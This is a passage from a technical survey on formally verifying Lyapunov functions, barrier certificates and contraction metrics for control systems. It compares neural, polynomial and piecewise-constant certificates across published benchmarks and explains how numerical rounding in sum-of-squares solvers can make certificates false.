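The grid check in the first section uses a Lipschitz bound, L, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. The simplest way to get L for a network is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices, since ReLU and tanh never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

In the two-neuron example, the hidden weights (2, 1) have norm √5 and the output weights (1, −1) have norm √2, so L = √10, or about 3.2, although the true slope never exceeds 1. With a slack of 0.3, each grid point covers about 0.095 on either side, so the interval needs 11 points, whereas bound propagation needed two pieces. The method works for any network and evaluates it only at the grid points, but L can overestimate the slope by more with each added layer.

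*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of cells by also bounding higher derivatives. For example, the slope of 0.01 + 5x² reaches 10 for x between −1 and 1, so a plain Lipschitz check at x = 0 covers only 0.001 on either side. If the verifier instead uses the slope at x = 0, which is zero, and a bound of 10 on the size of the second derivative, it can cover about 0.045 on either side. The paper's method proves the inequality to a chosen accuracy, outside an excluded set.

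### The trouble near the target

At the target, V cannot fall, so the quantity that should be negative is exactly zero, and its upper bound over any box containing the target is at least zero. Splitting the box doesn't help, because one of the smaller boxes still contains the target. Nearby boxes are also difficult to verify because, for a smooth V, the decrease typically shrinks with the square of the distance to the target. At a distance of 0.001 it may be only a millionth, and the error in the bounds has to be smaller than that. A barrier certificate avoids this problem if it decreases strictly everywhere on its zero surface.

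One solution is to allow a small tolerance. The α,β-CROWN tutorial's sample code for discrete time requires only that V one step later is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. V is then sure to fall only while it is above 10⁻⁵, so the proof shows that V eventually settles at about 10⁻⁵ or below, but not that it reaches zero.

Another way is to leave a small box around the target unchecked. A trajectory is then guaranteed to reach the box, but it may leave and re-enter it afterwards. Li and colleagues instead exclude a level set V ≤ c₁. V decreases just outside this set, so a trajectory that enters it can never leave. In the examples they list, the excluded set takes up at most 0.08% of the certified region.

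None of these methods proves that the system converges to the target itself unless a separate quadratic certificate covers the small neighbourhood around it. Li and colleagues argue that leaving this neighbourhood uncovered is acceptable for most practical purposes if it is small enough, which seems right for a drone that only has to hover near a point.

ReLU certificates have an advantage here because they are cone-shaped near the target, like the fan of triangles in the previous section. Since ∇V is constant on each piece, the verifier only has to bound f. Yarbrough and colleagues can therefore reduce the excluded radius to 10⁻⁶.

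### Verifying only inside the certified region

Earlier methods usually required V to decrease throughout a box and then certified the largest level set that fits inside it. This condition is stricter than necessary, since states in the box but outside that level set get no guarantee anyway. The certified region is also smaller than it could be, because the level set can grow only until it touches a side of the box.

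Yang and colleagues removed both problems in 2024 with a new condition for discrete-time systems. For every state x in the box, one of two things must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V one step later is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ > 0, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region consists of the states in the box with V < ρ. At each step from such a state, V shrinks by a fixed factor and the system stays in the box, so the next state is in the region too and V tends to zero. The verifier can discard a part of the box once it proves that V ≥ ρ there. Yang and colleagues run the verifier with different values of ρ to find the largest one that works.

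A simple system in which each step multiplies the state by 0.9 illustrates the gain. With V = |x|² and a box that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, the new condition certifies the whole square in two dimensions, while the old method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which has 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the ball would fill just 8% of the box.

The old condition, which required V to decrease throughout the box, failed on both drone tasks, and gradient search kept finding violations during training. With the new condition, both drones passed verification.

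| Task | Variables in V | Type of V | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | neural | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | neural | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

The main experiments used neural certificates only for the two smallest systems. In an additional test, Yang and colleagues certified a neural V for the four-variable pendulum with a stronger motor. All five tasks have neural controllers, but the results for six and eight variables don't show how well neural certificates scale.

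### Larger regions and faster proofs

Li and colleagues moved to continuous time in 2025 and changed how training finds the edge of the region of attraction. Their method trains V(x), which lies between 0 and 1, to approximate tanh(a∫|x(t)|ᵖdt), where the integral follows the trajectory starting at x and a and p are positive constants. This target value is below 1 if the trajectory converges quickly enough for the integral to be finite, and 1 if the trajectory never converges, because the integral is then infinite. In the ideal case, the states with V < 1 are therefore exactly the region of attraction, a result that goes back to a theorem of Zubov's.

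In practice, some training states come from inside the current estimate of this region and others from where V is close to 1. Purely random states would rarely land inside the region, which for the cart-pole ends up filling less than 1% of its box. The box grows during training to contain the trajectories that converge.

The paper reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of the baselines, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. The baselines for size were DITL, the method of Yang and colleagues, and a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, all for discrete-time systems. The table compares average region sizes with those of the best baseline for each system and gives the verification times.

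| System | State variables | Region, relative to best baseline | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3× | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9× | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 3.8× | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6.0× | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path following, tight steering limit | 2 | 5.0× | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Path following, loose steering limit | 2 | 5.1× | 114 s | 3.8 s |
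| Cart-pole | 4 | 330× | no answer | 21 h |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 149,000× | no time given | 58 h, partial proof |

By these averages, the smallest gains are 2.3-fold in size and 30-fold in speed, somewhat below the ranges the paper reports. The largest gain in size, for the drone, has not been formally proven. Gradient search found no violation in the drone's region, but one could still exist. The partial proof shows only that trajectories cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2, which follows from checking a thin shell just outside it. For a drone with 12 variables, Li and colleagues relied on more than a million simulated trajectories.

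The formally verified systems are the cart-pole and the four systems with two variables. The 330-fold gain on the cart-pole is impressive, though the best baseline there succeeded in only one of five runs. We can't attribute the gains to better certificates alone, because Li and colleagues also trained new controllers, and a better controller enlarges the true region of attraction.

Part of the speed comes from avoiding repeated runs. Li and colleagues check that V decreases wherever its value lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. When the verifier finds a violation near either level, it moves that level to exclude the violation and continues. Boxes that have already passed don't need to be checked again, because the new claim covers fewer states.

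Still, going from two variables to four raised the time from 4 seconds to 21 hours. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the products in ∇V·f, which linear bounds capture poorly. For example, if y and z each range from −1 to 1, the best linear lower bounds on yz give −1 at the centre, where the true value is 0.

### An exact test for ReLU barriers

A barrier B made of ReLU units is hard to verify where its linear pieces meet, because each piece has its own gradient. Most earlier tests used conditions that guarantee safety but are stricter than necessary, so a failed test did not show that the barrier was wrong. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. On every piece that the zero surface B = 0 passes through or runs along, including the piece's edges, the piece's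 own gradient must satisfy ∇B·f ≤ 0 wherever B = 0. Under mild assumptions about the surface, this condition holds if and only if the system can never leave the set B ≤ 0.

The condition is necessary because f is continuous. If one piece's gradient gives ∇B·f > 0 at a corner of the surface, the same is true at nearby points of the surface on that piece, away from the corner, and the system crosses there. An earlier exact condition required checking every combination of pieces that meet at a point, or 1,023 combinations for ten pieces, while the new one needs at most ten checks.

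The algorithm finds a first piece by repeatedly halving a line between a starting state and an unsafe state. It then moves from piece to piece along the zero surface, which reaches all the relevant pieces if the surface is connected. On each piece, an optimiser searches for a violation, and a single violation proves that the barrier is invalid. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For linear systems, a linear program determines directly whether a violation exists. With nonlinear dynamics, the result can be inconclusive because dReal may return "δ-satisfiable".

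Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidate barriers for systems with two to six variables, proving 17 valid and 7 invalid. The earlier method accepted five, and even those results depend on its optimiser having found the true optimum each time. Verification time rises steeply with dimension. A barrier with two layers of 96 units took 13 minutes in two dimensions, while one with two layers of 12 took 8.6 hours in six.

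### How far exact checking scales

Yarbrough and colleagues also check ReLU Lyapunov functions piece by piece, but over the whole region instead of along one surface. They keep this manageable by processing pieces in parallel. The first layer cuts the region into pieces, and each later layer cuts those pieces further. Each piece can be cut independently, so separate processors can work without exchanging information. In one test, on a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, the program listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes but did not check a certificate.

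The largest system with a complete proof in their November 2026 results is an epidemic model with ten state variables. Training and verification together took 77 seconds, and V had only 107 pieces. A robot arm with four variables and a neural controller of four 64-unit layers took 53 minutes and needed 3,010 pieces. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to how long the process takes. Much larger systems can be certified if they have special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, using the fact that raising the starting values can never lower the later ones.

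Yarbrough and colleagues also tested the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y from the section on polynomials, which has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. On the square from −10 to 10, training and verification took 8.3 seconds and produced a V with 73 pieces. The trajectory from (10, 10) travels far outside the square, so V proves convergence only from its largest level set inside the square, although they describe the whole square as certified.

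## Which class proves more on the same problem, and at what cost?

Results from different papers can't show which certificate class is best, because the systems, controllers and computers usually differ too. A fair test gives every class the same problem. Mazouz and colleagues came closest to this in 2024, when they compared their piecewise-constant barriers with sum-of-squares and neural barriers on noisy systems with two to eight state variables. Piecewise-constant barriers did best overall, but they did worse than neural barriers on coarse grids and only slightly better than sum-of-squares barriers on some problems. The researchers were testing their own method, so the details of the comparison matter.

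### Two small obstacles

The most revealing test has two state variables. Each step halves the state and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each variable. The state must stay in a rectangle 1.5 wide and 1 high for ten steps and avoid two square obstacles with sides of 0.04. One obstacle is only 0.03 from the set of starting states.

A sum-of-squares barrier of degree 30 proved a safety probability of 0.075 in 197 seconds. On a grid of 2,926 cells, a neural barrier with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units proved 0.93 in about 3,600 seconds, and a piecewise-constant barrier proved 0.93 in 69 seconds. The ranking depends on how fine the grid is. The piecewise-constant times below are for gradient descent and include computing the transition probabilities.

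| Cells | Piecewise-constant | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.494 in 9 s | 0.792 in 3,547 s |
| 1,225 | 0.800 in 15 s | 0.844 in 3,580 s |
| 1,444 | 0.921 in 19 s | 0.855 in 3,589 s |
| 2,926 | 0.927 in 69 s | 0.928 in 3,600 s |
| 24,336 | 0.938 in 4,087 s | 0.936 in 4,235 s |

With 900 cells, each cell is about as wide as an obstacle, so one obstacle can overlap four cells. The piecewise-constant method must treat all four as unsafe, which explains much of its poor result. On the finest grid, both methods take more than an hour and prove almost the same bound, so the 50-fold difference in speed disappears.

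The neural times hardly change from row to row, probably because every run had the same training budget of 60,000 steps. A network might have reached the same bound sooner, so these times don't measure how long neural barriers need. The appendix also lists β = 0.53 for the neural run with 2,926 cells, which would make its bound worthless. A value of 0.0053 reproduces the reported 0.928, so 0.53 is probably a misprint.

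The probability bound over ten steps is 1 − (η + 10β), where η is the barrier's largest value on the starting states and β is its largest expected increase per step. A polynomial cannot easily rise to 1 at the obstacle and stay low 0.03 away. At degree 30, η was 0.87, so the bound would be at most 0.13 even with β = 0. A piecewise-constant barrier can jump between neighbouring cells, and its η was close to zero, but with 900 cells its β was 0.051, which lowers the bound by about 0.5 over ten steps. The neural barrier on the same grid had η = 0.15 and β = 0.0061.

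None of the bounds is close to the true probability of staying safe, which we can calculate because the state would be Gaussian at every step without the unsafe sets. From the worst starting state, (−0.8, −0.2), the first step lands in the nearer obstacle with probability 0.0073. All other ways of failing add less than 0.0005, so the system stays safe with probability about 0.992.

A stochastic barrier can prove this too. Let B(x) be the probability that the system becomes unsafe within ten steps of starting at x. Then η is about 0.0077. Averaging B over the next state gives the probability of failure within eleven steps, and the eleventh step adds only about 0.00002, which is β. These values again give a bound of 0.992. So the gap between 0.938 and 0.992 comes from the searches and their approximations, and better ones could close it.

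The polynomial result may also understate what polynomial barriers can prove. In Amorese and Lahijanian's very similar test, described in the section on polynomials, sum-of-squares barriers proved up to 0.412 with high-degree multipliers.

### Larger systems and missing runs

The table gives each method's best bound on the other six problems, with the shortest time in which it reached that bound.

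| System | Variables | Sum of squares | Neural | Piecewise-constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no obstacles | 2 | 0.992 in 458 s | 0.976 in 4,086 s | 0.999 in 27 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999 in 8 s | 0.999 in 4,243 s | 1.00 in 7 s |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 0 | not run | 0.998 in 2,057 s |
| Drone, no obstacles | 6 | 0.900 in 8,629 s | not run | 0.912 in 10,001 s |
| Drone, obstacles | 6 | 0 | not run | 0.900 in 10,297 s |
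| Drone | 8 | 0 | not run | 0.560 in 41,663 s |

All three classes do well on the pendulum, even though one neural network models its motion and another controls it. Mazouz and colleagues point out that the pendulum's starting set lies in the middle of the safe set, which suits a polynomial. In the linear system without obstacles, the starting set is off to one side, and a polynomial needed degree 36 to prove a bound of 0.992. With 64 constants, the same bound was proved in less than a tenth of a second.

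On the drone problem without obstacles, the piecewise-constant method reached 0.901 in 3,419 seconds, while polynomials took more than twice as long to reach 0.900. A quadratic barrier proved only 0.584 but took just 0.2 seconds, so it may be enough for a quick first estimate.

Two obstacles reduced the polynomial bound for the same drone from 0.900 to zero. Each obstacle is a box with sides of 0.02 in all six variables, so the drone hits one only if its position, speeds, roll angle and roll rate all fall in narrow ranges at once, whereas a wall blocks a position at any speed. The result shows that excluding a tiny region can make a polynomial search fail, but it is weaker evidence about flying around real objects.

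Mazouz and colleagues left out some neural runs because of memory limits and because existing neural methods could not handle controllers that switch between rules. These omissions are not failures, but they mean the benchmark can't be used to compare neural barriers with the other classes on problems with more than two variables.

### The same class in different software

Mazouz and colleagues ran another set of tests in 2026 for StochasticBarrier.jl, their toolbox for polynomial and piecewise-constant barriers. One test compares three programs that search over sum-of-squares polynomials. The test system has two variables, and each step multiplies the state by 0.95 and adds noise.

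| Degree | StochasticBarrierFunctions (MATLAB) | PRoTECT (Python) | StochasticBarrier.jl (Julia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 in 75 s | 0.94 in 1.5 s | 0.94 in 0.02 s |
| 12 | 0 in 2,582 s | 0.99 in 77 s | 0.99 in 0.21 s |
| 30 | out of memory | 0.99 in 9,570 s | 0.99 in 107 s |

Every column uses the same certificate class, yet one program proves nothing and the other two differ in speed by a factor of about 75 or more. A benchmark that used only the MATLAB program would make polynomial certificates look useless here.

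The toolbox paper puts the speed-up of StochasticBarrier.jl over its closest competitor, PRoTECT, at up to four orders of magnitude in the abstract but up to 1,000 times in the introduction. In the detailed results, StochasticBarrier.jl was roughly 60 to 370 times faster where both programs proved a useful bound. The only ratio above 1,000 comes from a drone with six variables, for which PRoTECT ran for 9,587 seconds and failed, while StochasticBarrier.jl proved a bound of 0.89 in 0.14 seconds.

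The toolbox paper also states that piecewise-constant barriers consistently outperform polynomials, but its pendulum results are more mixed. With 120 cells, a quadratic barrier proved a bound of 0.93 in 29 seconds, while a piecewise-constant barrier proved 0.88 in 0.4 seconds. With 480 cells, the piecewise-constant barrier proved 0.97 and the quadratic one 0.94.

Some results changed a lot between the two papers. For what appears to be the same pendulum, the piecewise-constant bound with 120 cells fell from 1.00 to 0.88, although the new starting set is smaller. The reason is unclear. On a two-variable linear system with the same dynamics as in 2024, a degree-30 polynomial proved a bound of 0.90 in 2,163 seconds, compared with 0.978 in 151 seconds before. The new problem should be easier, because its safe set is larger and its starting states lie around the point where the system settles.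 The toolbox sets the degree of the multipliers to 2 by default, which may have weakened the polynomial results.

Polynomials did much better on the six-variable drone. In 2026, a degree-4 barrier proved 1.00 in 3.4 seconds, while in 2024 a degree-8 barrier needed more than two hours to prove 0.900. The newer test has a different controller and a tenth of the noise, so better software may explain only part of the gain. Still, the result shows that polynomials can handle six variables if the rest of the problem is easy.

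### Regions of attraction

A stability certificate is naturally measured by the size of the region of attraction it proves. In noisy systems, that region also depends on the required probability of convergence. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) proves a lower bound on this probability. Suppose V is positive away from the target, and its expected rate of change is negative at every state with V < c except the target. Then a trajectory starting at a state x with V(x) < c converges to the target without leaving the set V < c, with probability at least 1 − V(x)/c.

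A small example shows how the choice of V affects the bound. A single state variable x drifts towards zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero, while continuous Gaussian noise perturbs it in proportion to the same distance. The expected rate of change of V is then −xV′(x) + ½x²V″(x). We want a trajectory that starts at x = 0.5 to converge without reaching ±1.

- With V = x², the expected rate is −x², and the bound is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
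- With V = x² + x⁴/2, the expected rate is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. V is 0.28125 at the start and 1.5 at the edge, so the bound is 0.8125.
- The true probability is 0.875. The expected value of |x|³ stays constant until the state reaches ±1, so the chance of getting there is 0.5³ = 0.125.

V proves more the closer its shape is to |x|³. A neural network can approximate this shape, but so can higher-degree polynomials.

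Su and colleagues train a network to solve a version of Zubov's equation for noisy systems. In the ideal case, the solution is below 1 exactly at the states that have some chance of converging. They extend earlier work that trained networks on the original Zubov equation for systems without noise and verified them with SMT solvers. Near the target they use a quadratic certificate, and they check both it and the network with dReal.

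In one reported comparison, a neural network proved larger regions than sum-of-squares polynomials could. The researchers who ran it had also extended the polynomial method to nonlinear noisy systems. The two approaches differ in more than function class, though. The network learns from an equation whose solution marks out the whole region, so part of its advantage may come from this training target, and polynomials fitted to the same target might also do better.

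Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, combine two classes in one certificate for systems without noise:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)|² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a small tanh network and P is a positive definite matrix. If φ is constant, V is an ordinary quadratic. The best V of this form is therefore at least as good as the best quadratic with an allowed P. Their training loss directly rewards the number of grid points inside the certified region, and dReal checks the result. On two nonlinear examples, they report much less conservatism than with traditional Lyapunov functions. The extra terms can't make the best available certificate worse, but they do make checking harder, because the verifier now has to deal with the network.

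### A constant, a polynomial and a network

Studies of neural certificates rarely check whether a much simpler certificate would have been enough. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, checked after training his networks and found that a matrix with two nonzero entries was enough for his main test system.

A contraction metric proves that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. It is a symmetric, positive definite matrix M(x) that may vary with the state. It measures the squared distance between x and a nearby state x + v as vᵀM(x)v. These distances shrink at rate λ or faster wherever

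Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ⪯ 0.

Here A(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics f, and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory, which is zero if M is constant. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that multiplying the matrix by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives a number that is at most zero for every vector v.

The test system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²

on the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2, with a target rate of λ = 0.4. Its matrix of partial derivatives is A = [[−1, 0], [2x₁, −1]]. Preciado's choice was M = [[12, 0], [0, 1]], or diag(12, 1) for short. Then

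AᵀM + MA = [[−24, 2x₁], [2x₁, −2]] and 2λM = [[9.6, 0], [0, 0.8]],

and their sum is [[−14.4, 2x₁], [2x₁, −1.2]]. To apply the determinant test, flip the signs. The top-left entry becomes 14.4, and the determinant is 14.4 × 1.2 − 4x₁² = 17.28 − 4x₁². Even at the edges of the square, where x₁² = 4, this is 1.28, so the condition holds everywhere.

The identity matrix would fail because the determinant would be 1.44 − 4x₁², which is negative once |x₁| exceeds 0.6. A weight of 12 on x₁ makes differences in x₁ count for more, so their decay outweighs the differences they cause in x₂. The guarantee still applies only while trajectories stay in the square, and one that starts at (2, 2) leaves it immediately.

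Preciado trained two kinds of metric for the same system, with 20 runs each. Both have the form M = 0.1·I + LᵀL, where L is a triangular matrix. In the polynomial version, the entries of L are linear in the state, and in the neural version, a network with six tanh units computes them. The verifier uses a Lipschitz bound over a grid, as in the previous section. For the trained metrics, the last two columns give medians over the runs that passed.

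| Metric | Parameters | Grid | Runs that passed | Rate proved | Largest temporary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(12, 1) | 2 | none | checked by hand | 0.42 | 3.5× |
| Polynomial | 9 | 2,001² | 19 of 20 | 0.405 | 6.5× |
| Neural | 39 | 8,001² | 13 of 20 | 0.401 | 7.2× |

The temporary growth matters because M may weight some directions more than others, so ordinary distances can increase for a while even as the distance measured by M shrinks. The hand-picked matrix has the best guarantee in both columns, although training aimed only for a rate of 0.4. Its rate comes from the same determinant, which for general λ is 48(1 − λ)² − 4x₁² and stays positive on the whole square for λ up to about 0.42.

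The neural metrics needed 16 times as many grid points as the polynomials, and each round of checking took about 11.3 seconds instead of 0.5. Only one of the 13 neural metrics that passed also passed on the polynomials' coarser grid. The certified slack was similar for both classes, but the median Lipschitz bound was 413 for the networks and 8.6 for the polynomials. The networks may vary more sharply, or the bounds on them may be looser, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

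It also does not show that polynomials are the better class in general. Preciado writes that the neural test is "not a controlled comparison of expressiveness alone", because the starting values, training settings and grid also differed. The choice of verifier changed the checking time more than the choice between polynomials and networks did. When he rechecked three of the polynomial metrics with a method that splits boxes only where necessary, it took between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds on a grid, though the two methods prove slightly different margins.

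A second experiment gives better evidence for expressive metrics. It uses a model of two connected power generators, whose state consists of an angle δ and a speed ω, both measured from their normal values:

dδ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −ω/2 − (sin(δ + π/3) − sin(π/3))

The target rate is 0.05, and the metrics are again networks with six units. On the square from −0.25 to 0.25, all 20 runs of the counterexample loop passed, but so did the constant matrix [[1, 1/2], [1/2, 2]]. On the square from −0.5 to 0.5, no run passed at first, but two of the 20 metrics passed after Preciado gave the verifier eight times as many boxes, without further training. No run passed on an even larger square.

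The constant matrix fails on the middle square. Preciado notes that this does not rule out other constant matrices, but the determinant test does. The system has A = [[0, 1], [−k, −1/2]] with k = cos(δ + π/3), and k ranges from 0.024 to 0.854 on the middle square. Any constant candidate can be scaled to M = [[1, q], [q, r]], which makes the top-left entry of the contraction condition 0.1 − 2kq. At k = 0.024, this entry is negative only if q is greater than about 2.1. At k = 0.854, the determinant condition is a quadratic inequality in r that has a solution only if q is less than about 0.53, so no q satisfies both conditions.

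The two networks therefore prove something that no constant metric can. Training and both rounds of checking together took a median of only about 11 seconds per run. The other 18 runs produced no proof, usually because the verifier reached its box limit, so some of those metrics may also be valid.

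## When do rounding errors make a certificate false?

So far we have treated the numbers in a certificate as exact. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits, and the solvers that search for certificates often stop well short of that accuracy. The resulting errors are harmless if the certificate's inequalities hold by a larger margin than the errors could remove. Otherwise, a solver can report success on a false certificate.

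### An identity that almost holds

An SOS proof for a polynomial p needs a Gram matrix Q that satisfies p = zᵀQz exactly. Solvers return a Q for which the two sides differ slightly. The largest difference in any coefficient is called the residual. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) gives a typical residual of about 10⁻⁸.

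Most of this error comes from stopping the solver early. A linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible set, and the simplex method reaches that corner after finitely many steps. *Sum-of-square optimization for verification* (Roux, 2018) points out that semidefinite programs have no equivalent method. Their solvers move through the interior of the feasible set and stop when they are close enough to an optimum.

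Magron (2019), in *Two-player games between polynomial optimizers and semidefinite solvers*, gives a small example. For the polynomial a² − 2ab + b², a solver might return the square (1.00001a − 0.99998b)². This expands to about 1.00002a² − 1.99998ab + 0.99996b², so no coefficient is off by more than about 0.00004. The original polynomial equals (a − b)², so it is never negative. But a² − 2.00001ab + b² is just as close to the solver's square, and it equals −0.00001 at a = b = 1. At this accuracy, the solver's square matches both polynomials, so it doesn't prove that either is nonnegative.

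The effect of a residual depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of the region. If x lies between −1 and 1, an error of 10⁻⁸ in one coefficient changes the polynomial's value by at most 10⁻⁸. At x = 3, the same error in the coefficient of x³⁰ changes it by about two million. Rescaling the variables so that the region fits inside a box from −1 to 1 therefore helps, but errors in different coefficients can still add up. A polynomial of degree 8 in six variables has 3,003 coefficients, so an error of 10⁻⁸ in each can produce a total error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

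Small rounding errors do less damage to stochastic barriers. If the expected increase per step, β, is 10⁻⁸ larger than reported, the safety probability over ten steps is only 10⁻⁷ lower. But an ordinary barrier certificate's proof is invalid if trajectories can cross the barrier at even one place.

### False certificates that solvers accepted

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, found a false barrier for the system

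dx₁/dt = 2x₁ − x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = 2x₁² − x₂

with starting states around (0, −2) and unsafe states around (0, 1). They used SOSTOOLS, a MATLAB program that turns SOS problems into semidefinite programs. It reported a feasibility ratio of 1.0000, which indicates success, and no numerical errors. But when they plotted the barrier, they saw trajectories crossing it into the region that contains the unsafe states. The system itself is safe, and they proved this with two polynomials used together. In their experience, larger matrices and higher degrees make false certificates more likely.

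Roux (2022), in a talk on the same work as the 2017 paper, shows a false result that we can check by hand. A program starts with (x₁, x₂) in a disc of radius 1.5 around the origin. On each pass it replaces x₁ with x₁x₂, and then replaces x₂ with minus the new x₁. A numerical optimiser returned

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

as a polynomial that stays non-negative however long the program runs. Such a polynomial is a loop invariant, which plays the same role for a program as a barrier does for a machine. But if we start at (1.06, 1.06), the state moves to about (1.12, −1.12), (−1.26, 1.26), (−1.59, 1.59) and (−2.54, 2.54), where p is about −70. The optimiser gave no warning.

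Published results contain such mistakes too. Roux shows that a degree-6 invariant in a 2015 paper by Adjé, Garoche and Magron is false. In *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) concluded that solver results are often unreliable and found that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming often did not meet their needs.

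Martin-Dorel and Roux give counts for 18 candidate loop invariants taken from this line of research:

| Status in 2017 | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Proved by their method | 8 |
| False, with a known counterexample | 3 |
| True, but proved only with another solver or extra preprocessing | 2 |
| Unknown | 5 |

So at least one in six of the certificates was false. These are difficult test problems, some with polynomials of degree 30, so the proportion does not apply to certificates in general.

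Dai and colleagues recommend rechecking every candidate with exact algebra. Their program takes a few seconds for polynomials of degree up to 6 in fewer than five variables, but in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so larger certificates need another approach.

### Leaving room for the error

We can sometimes prove that p is a sum of squares without removing the residual. Let δ be the residual and s the number of rows in Q. We can distribute the coefficient errors over the entries of a symmetric matrix E so that Q + E reproduces p exactly and no entry of E exceeds δ in absolute value. Adding E lowers the smallest eigenvalue of Q by at most sδ. So if that eigenvalue is at least sδ, Q + E is positive semidefinite and p is a sum of squares.

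Löfberg proposed this test in 2009. It never computes E, because knowing that E exists is enough. With six variables and degree 8, Q has 210 rows, so for a residual of 10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue of Q must be at least 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The polynomial x⁴ − 2x³ − x² + 2x + 2 from the section on sums of squares shows how much the choice of Q matters. Its Gram matrices depend on a free number t, and any t between about −1.35 and −1 works. At t = −1.2 the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.076, so the test for this three-row matrix tolerates a residual of up to 0.025. At t = −1, which gives the neat formula (x² − x − 1)² + 1², the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the test tolerates no error.

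Solvers often return a matrix near the edge of the valid set, where the test fails. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) describes a remedy called padding. The user asks the solver from the start for a Q that stays positive semidefinite after subtracting sδ from each diagonal entry. The residual isn't known yet, but the solver's stopping tolerance gives a usable estimate.

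The eigenvalue test is also subject to rounding errors. It uses the Cholesky algorithm, which tries to write a matrix as RᵀR and fails if it would have to take the square root of a negative number. With rounding, it can succeed on a slightly indefinite matrix. A theorem that Rump published in 2006 gives a small number c to subtract from the diagonal beforehand, so that success proves the original matrix is positive definite. For a matrix with 210 rows and entries of about 1, c is about 5 × 10⁻¹², which is negligible compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

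Martin-Dorel and Roux carried out the whole test inside Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. An ordinary solver supplies Q, and Coq checks it, so nobody has to trust the solver. Finding and checking one invariant of degree 16 in three variables took 21 seconds with the check outside Coq and 324 seconds with the check inside it. Most of the extra time went on imitating floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers.

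### Turning decimals into fractions

The other common repair removes the residual. Peyrl and Parrilo's method rounds the entries of Q to fractions, then projects the result onto the set of matrices that reproduce p exactly. The projection divides each coefficient's error equally among the entries that produce it.

In the example above, the coefficient of x² is the sum of the middle entry and the two copies of t, and it should be −1. Suppose rounding gives a middle entry of 1.41 and t = −1.2, so that the sum is −0.99. The projection subtracts 1/300 from each of the three entries. The middle entry becomes 211/150, t becomes −361/300, and the sum is exactly −1. The determinant test, done in fractions, then confirms that the new matrix is positive semidefinite.

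In *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2011) applied a similar idea to barrier certificates for machines that switch between several rules of motion. They used Gauss-Newton iteration, a standard method, to reduce the error in the solver's answer, and then looked for nearby fractions that meet the barrier conditions exactly.

A third repair builds an exact Q from a solution to the dual problem, which most solvers work on alongside the original. It rounds that solution to a positive definite matrix M of fractions and sets Q = MWM, where W is unknown. Entries of W that correspond to the same power of the variables must be equal, so W has exactly as many unknowns as p has coefficients. Solving for W exactly then gives a Q that reproduces p, however roughly M was rounded. The remaining check is that W ⪰ 0, which can fail if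 M was a poor choice. A dual solution that passes is called a rational dual certificate.

Fractions are easy to trust but can be slow, because their numerators and denominators may grow very large during a long calculation. Roux compared Löfberg's test with rounding to fractions inside Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver. On 168 numerical problems, many of them from control software, Alt-Ergo proved 27 alone, 36 with rounding to fractions, and 163 with Löfberg's test. But on a standard collection of 6,549 problems, the two methods proved almost the same number, 3,996 and 4,015. Roux recommends trying Löfberg's test first, then fractions if that fails and the problem is small.

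### When there is no room for error

Both repairs need a Gram matrix that stays valid when its free entries change slightly. If such a matrix exists, the problem is strictly feasible. None exists if p equals zero at some state where z is not zero. At that state zᵀQz = 0, so every valid Gram matrix Q has a zero eigenvalue.

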